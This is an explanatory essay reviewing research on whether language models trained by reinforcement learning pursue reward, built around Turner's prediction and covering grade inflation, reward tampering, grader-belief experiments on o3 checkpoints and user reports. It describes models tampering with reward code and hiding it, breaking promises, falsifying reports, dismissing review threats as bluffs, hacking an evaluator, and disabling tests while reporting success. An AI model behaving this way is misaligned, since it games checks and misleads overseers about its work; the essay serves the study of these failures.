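The paper also proves that inflating grades is the best policy under certain conditions. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the model can always give itself a 1, and that honest work earns at most r per step on average, where r is less than 1. Inflating at every step is worth 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Working honestly for one step and then inflating is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r, so inflating is always better. If r is 0.2 and γ is 0.9, inflating at every step is worth 10, and starting with an honest step is worth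 at most 9.2.

The proof establishes an incentive, but neither the proof nor the experiment shows that the models wanted reward. The training method was REINFORCE, one of the policy-gradient methods that Turner's 2022 essay was about. When a model happens to write a high grade, it gets more reward than usual, and the method makes it more likely to write high grades again. This would happen even if the model had no concept of reward. The answer no longer affects the reward, so training stops teaching the task.

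A habit of writing "1" and a desire for reward would therefore produce the same graph. The experiment had no condition that could separate them, such as telling the trained models that low grades would now earn the reward. A model that wanted reward and understood the change would switch to 0, while a model with only the habit would keep writing 1.

### From flattery to tampering

For an earlier paper, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, from flattering users to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then put the model in a new environment where it could edit the code that calculated its reward.

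The trained model rarely tampered with its reward. Turner counts 8 cases in about 33,000 trials. Anthropic's summary gives 45 in 32,768, including 7 in which the model also changed the tests to hide what it had done. The total depends on what is counted, but even the higher figure is about 0.14%. Turner takes this as support for his prediction that trained systems won't mainly pursue the reward signal. The training did have some effect, though, because a model without it never tampered in 100,000 trials. The result is more than two years old, and newer models are much better at finding opportunities to tamper.

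Later work looked at what else models learn when cheating is rewarded. Anthropic showed in 2025 that models that learned to cheat in its real training environments also misbehaved in unrelated situations, according to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). The three researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute, studied the same effect outside a company's own training system.

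A technique called inoculation prompting suggests that a learned desire for reward explains at most part of why models that cheat in training also misbehave more widely. The trainers tell the model during training that the cheat is acceptable, and still give it the same reward for the same behaviour. Højmark and colleagues note that this partly prevents the wider misbehaviour. If a growing desire for reward explained all of it, permission to cheat should make little difference. Some of the effect seems to depend on what the model infers from its cheating, for instance that it is the kind of system that breaks rules.

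### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A more direct way to separate motive from behaviour is to keep the task the same and change what the model believes its grader rewards. If the behaviour also changes, a fixed habit can't fully explain it.

The obvious way to test whether a model pursues the score is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but capable models may recognise this as a test. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research tried it on GPT-5.5. When the grader and the users preferred different coding styles, the model leaned towards the grader by 40 percentage points. After the researchers added one line hinting at a hidden task, it leaned towards the users by 5 points. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the situation described to the model. It found that metagaming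 increased during parts of the training of o3 and newer models.

The researchers gave the model the belief beforehand by training it on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents. One copy of the model was trained on documents describing a grader that rewards double quotation marks in code and an OpenAI leadership that wants single ones. A second copy was trained on documents with these preferences reversed. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the models had no described behaviour to imitate.

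The documents had to include a rival to the grader. If a model had learned only that the grader liked double quotes, it might have inferred that users liked them too, and used them to please the users. With R as the share of programs that use double quotes, the measure is

gap = R(grader wants double, leadership wants single) − R(grader wants single, leadership wants double)

If a model uses double quotes 80% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both has a gap of zero, and one that follows the leadership has a negative gap. (The researchers mostly report the gap in log-odds, a scale on which differences near 0% or 100% count for more.)

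They first tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. It usually identified which of these a model had been trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers think this model had learned its preference poorly.

They then studied four checkpoints (saved versions) of o3 from capabilities-focused training, before safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more than the earlier ones. The gaps changed comparatively little when the conflict was between users, leadership and EU law, which makes it less likely that the later checkpoints were just more responsive to anybody's wishes.

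In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by promising a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then using it.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. The large change came when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and it then mostly kept its word. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a regulatory report.

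Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the unit tests. In one coding style, the average lean towards the grader rose after this training from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned these cheats, so gpt-oss-120b, at least, had apparently learned something more general than how to edit a test file.

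This is much better evidence of a motive than the self-grading experiment, because the behaviour changes with the model's belief about the grader. But it comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. Also, when the o3 checkpoints reasoned about the documents, they wrote almost entirely about the grader's preferences. They may have recalled those preferences better because they were more motivated to satisfy the grader, or they may have followed the grader because they recalled its preferences better. The researchers checked several alternative explanations, including that later checkpoints absorb documents more easily, and found none that accounted for the trend.

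Their definition of reward-seeking is also broader than reward optimisation. It covers any model that adjusts its behaviour to what it believes a grader rewards, whether or not it values that reward for its own sake. The grader can be part of a test or a monitor after release. A model that seeks its judges' approval could therefore count as a reward-seeker even if it doesn't aim for the score used in training.

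### Odd numbers and hidden hints

In the promise test, the model still finishes the task when it cheats. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* instead puts the instruction and the reward in conflict. The model receives an instruction to give one kind of number and a hint that an odd number will earn the reward, so if it follows the hint, it fails to do the stated task.

The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one or the released version of o3, which had been through safety training. It sometimes did so even when told that using the hint would be misaligned, or that people would review its reasoning if it did. In some of the cases with a threat of review, it concluded that the threat was a bluff. It also decoded hints written in Brainfuck, a programming language that is extremely hard to reason in. A simple habit of copying whatever number appears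 in a hint wouldn't explain that much effort.

The model could still want the reward only as a means to some other goal. It might seek high reward during training so that its trainers leave that goal alone. One commenter thinks this is unlikely here, because a system with a long-term plan would avoid cheating so openly. One of the researchers replies that the model had not yet had safety training, so it had little reason to think that open cheating would have bad consequences for it. A system that first sought reward to serve another goal could also come to seek it without thinking about that goal, much as Byrnes came to reach for his phone without thinking about Twitter.

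To settle whether the model pursues the score or the task, researchers would normally test whether it is honest about its aims. But almost any question about reward makes the model reason at length about what the questioner really wants, and that reasoning could support nearly any interpretation. The researcher concluded about the late checkpoint that "we can't tell what it is".

### Why don't they cheat all the time?

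If these systems pursued reward everywhere, they should be very frustrating to use. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2026), gives the example of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. Yet nostalgebraist uses it almost every day and has hardly ever seen it cheat. For example, the model doesn't look for an answer key to steal when discussing software design, where none exists.

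nostalgebraist distinguishes reflexes that reward has instilled from the flexible pursuit of reward. A reflex stays the same when the situation changes, whereas a system pursuing reward adapts. Many of models' annoying habits in ordinary use look like reflexes. For example, a user can tell a model that he dislikes how it exaggerates its success, and the model will readily agree and then do it again. If it were exaggerating to please him, it should stop once he objects.

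This is a good argument against the idea that models pursue approval in every conversation. It doesn't rule out reward-seeking in training and tests, and nostalgebraist accepts that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants. nostalgebraist thinks the OpenAI agents that hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to cheat in an evaluation behaved like systems that seek a high grade.

Other users have had worse experiences. One commenter regularly leaves a model running for hours with instructions to continue until several hundred tests pass. The model reports success, but he finds that it has disabled 15 tests as "impossible" and hard-coded the answers to 10 others. He sees little of this when he supervises closely. He suspects that the behavior depends on how long a model works alone, not on whether it thinks someone is grading it. These explanations are hard to separate because much of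 the training that rewards test results also involves long stretches without human supervision.

Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as behavior that depends on the kind of input, so the same model can seek reward in one setting and not in another. We therefore can't use a rate measured on coding tests to infer how often the model seeks reward in a conversation about someone's health.

### Turner's test

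Turner has said he would be wrong if someone published a credible demonstration of a system, trained by reinforcement learning, that meets three conditions. Given a clear choice between getting more reward and completing the task, the system must prefer the reward over 70% of the time and in varied settings. This preference must come from standard training, not from instructions or examples that teach the system to maximise reward. The system must also try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns reward.

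| Result | Prefers reward to the task in over 70% of varied cases? | Comes from standard training? | Tries to influence the reward signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that grade themselves | Untested, since they could do the task and still give themselves a 1 | Doubtful, since the grade was the reward | Arguably |
| *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* | No | No, the tasks were built to teach cheating | Yes, in about 0.14% of trials at most |
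| Late o3 checkpoint, promise test | No, it breaks the promise to finish the task | Yes, apart from the added beliefs | No |
| Late o3 checkpoint, number test | Sometimes leaves the task undone, but in one simple setting | Yes | No |
| Redwood's cheating models | Not shown outside coding | Arguably | Arguably, by editing the tests |

None of these results meets all three conditions. Across a wider set of tests for reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of cases, well short of 70%. Redwood's models come closest to meeting the third condition, because the tests they edited determined their reward. But Højmark and colleagues measured how far those models followed a grader's preferred coding style, and a model can do that without giving up the task.

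Turner makes a second prediction, about systems that become reward optimisers "spontaneously". A counterexample would have to meet the same three conditions and include evidence that the system wasn't imitating a stereotype of reward-seeking AI learned from human writing. Researchers could, for instance, repeat the result with a model trained on no text about AI, which none of the experiments here did.

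The third condition makes the test stricter than Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, which requires only that a system reliably choose reward over the task. A future model might give the rewarded number in 95% of cases, and do the equivalent in hundreds of other tasks, but never touch the reward function. It would be a reward optimiser by his definition, yet his prediction would still stand. A model could also meet all three conditions while seeking reward only to stop its trainers from changing another goal it has.
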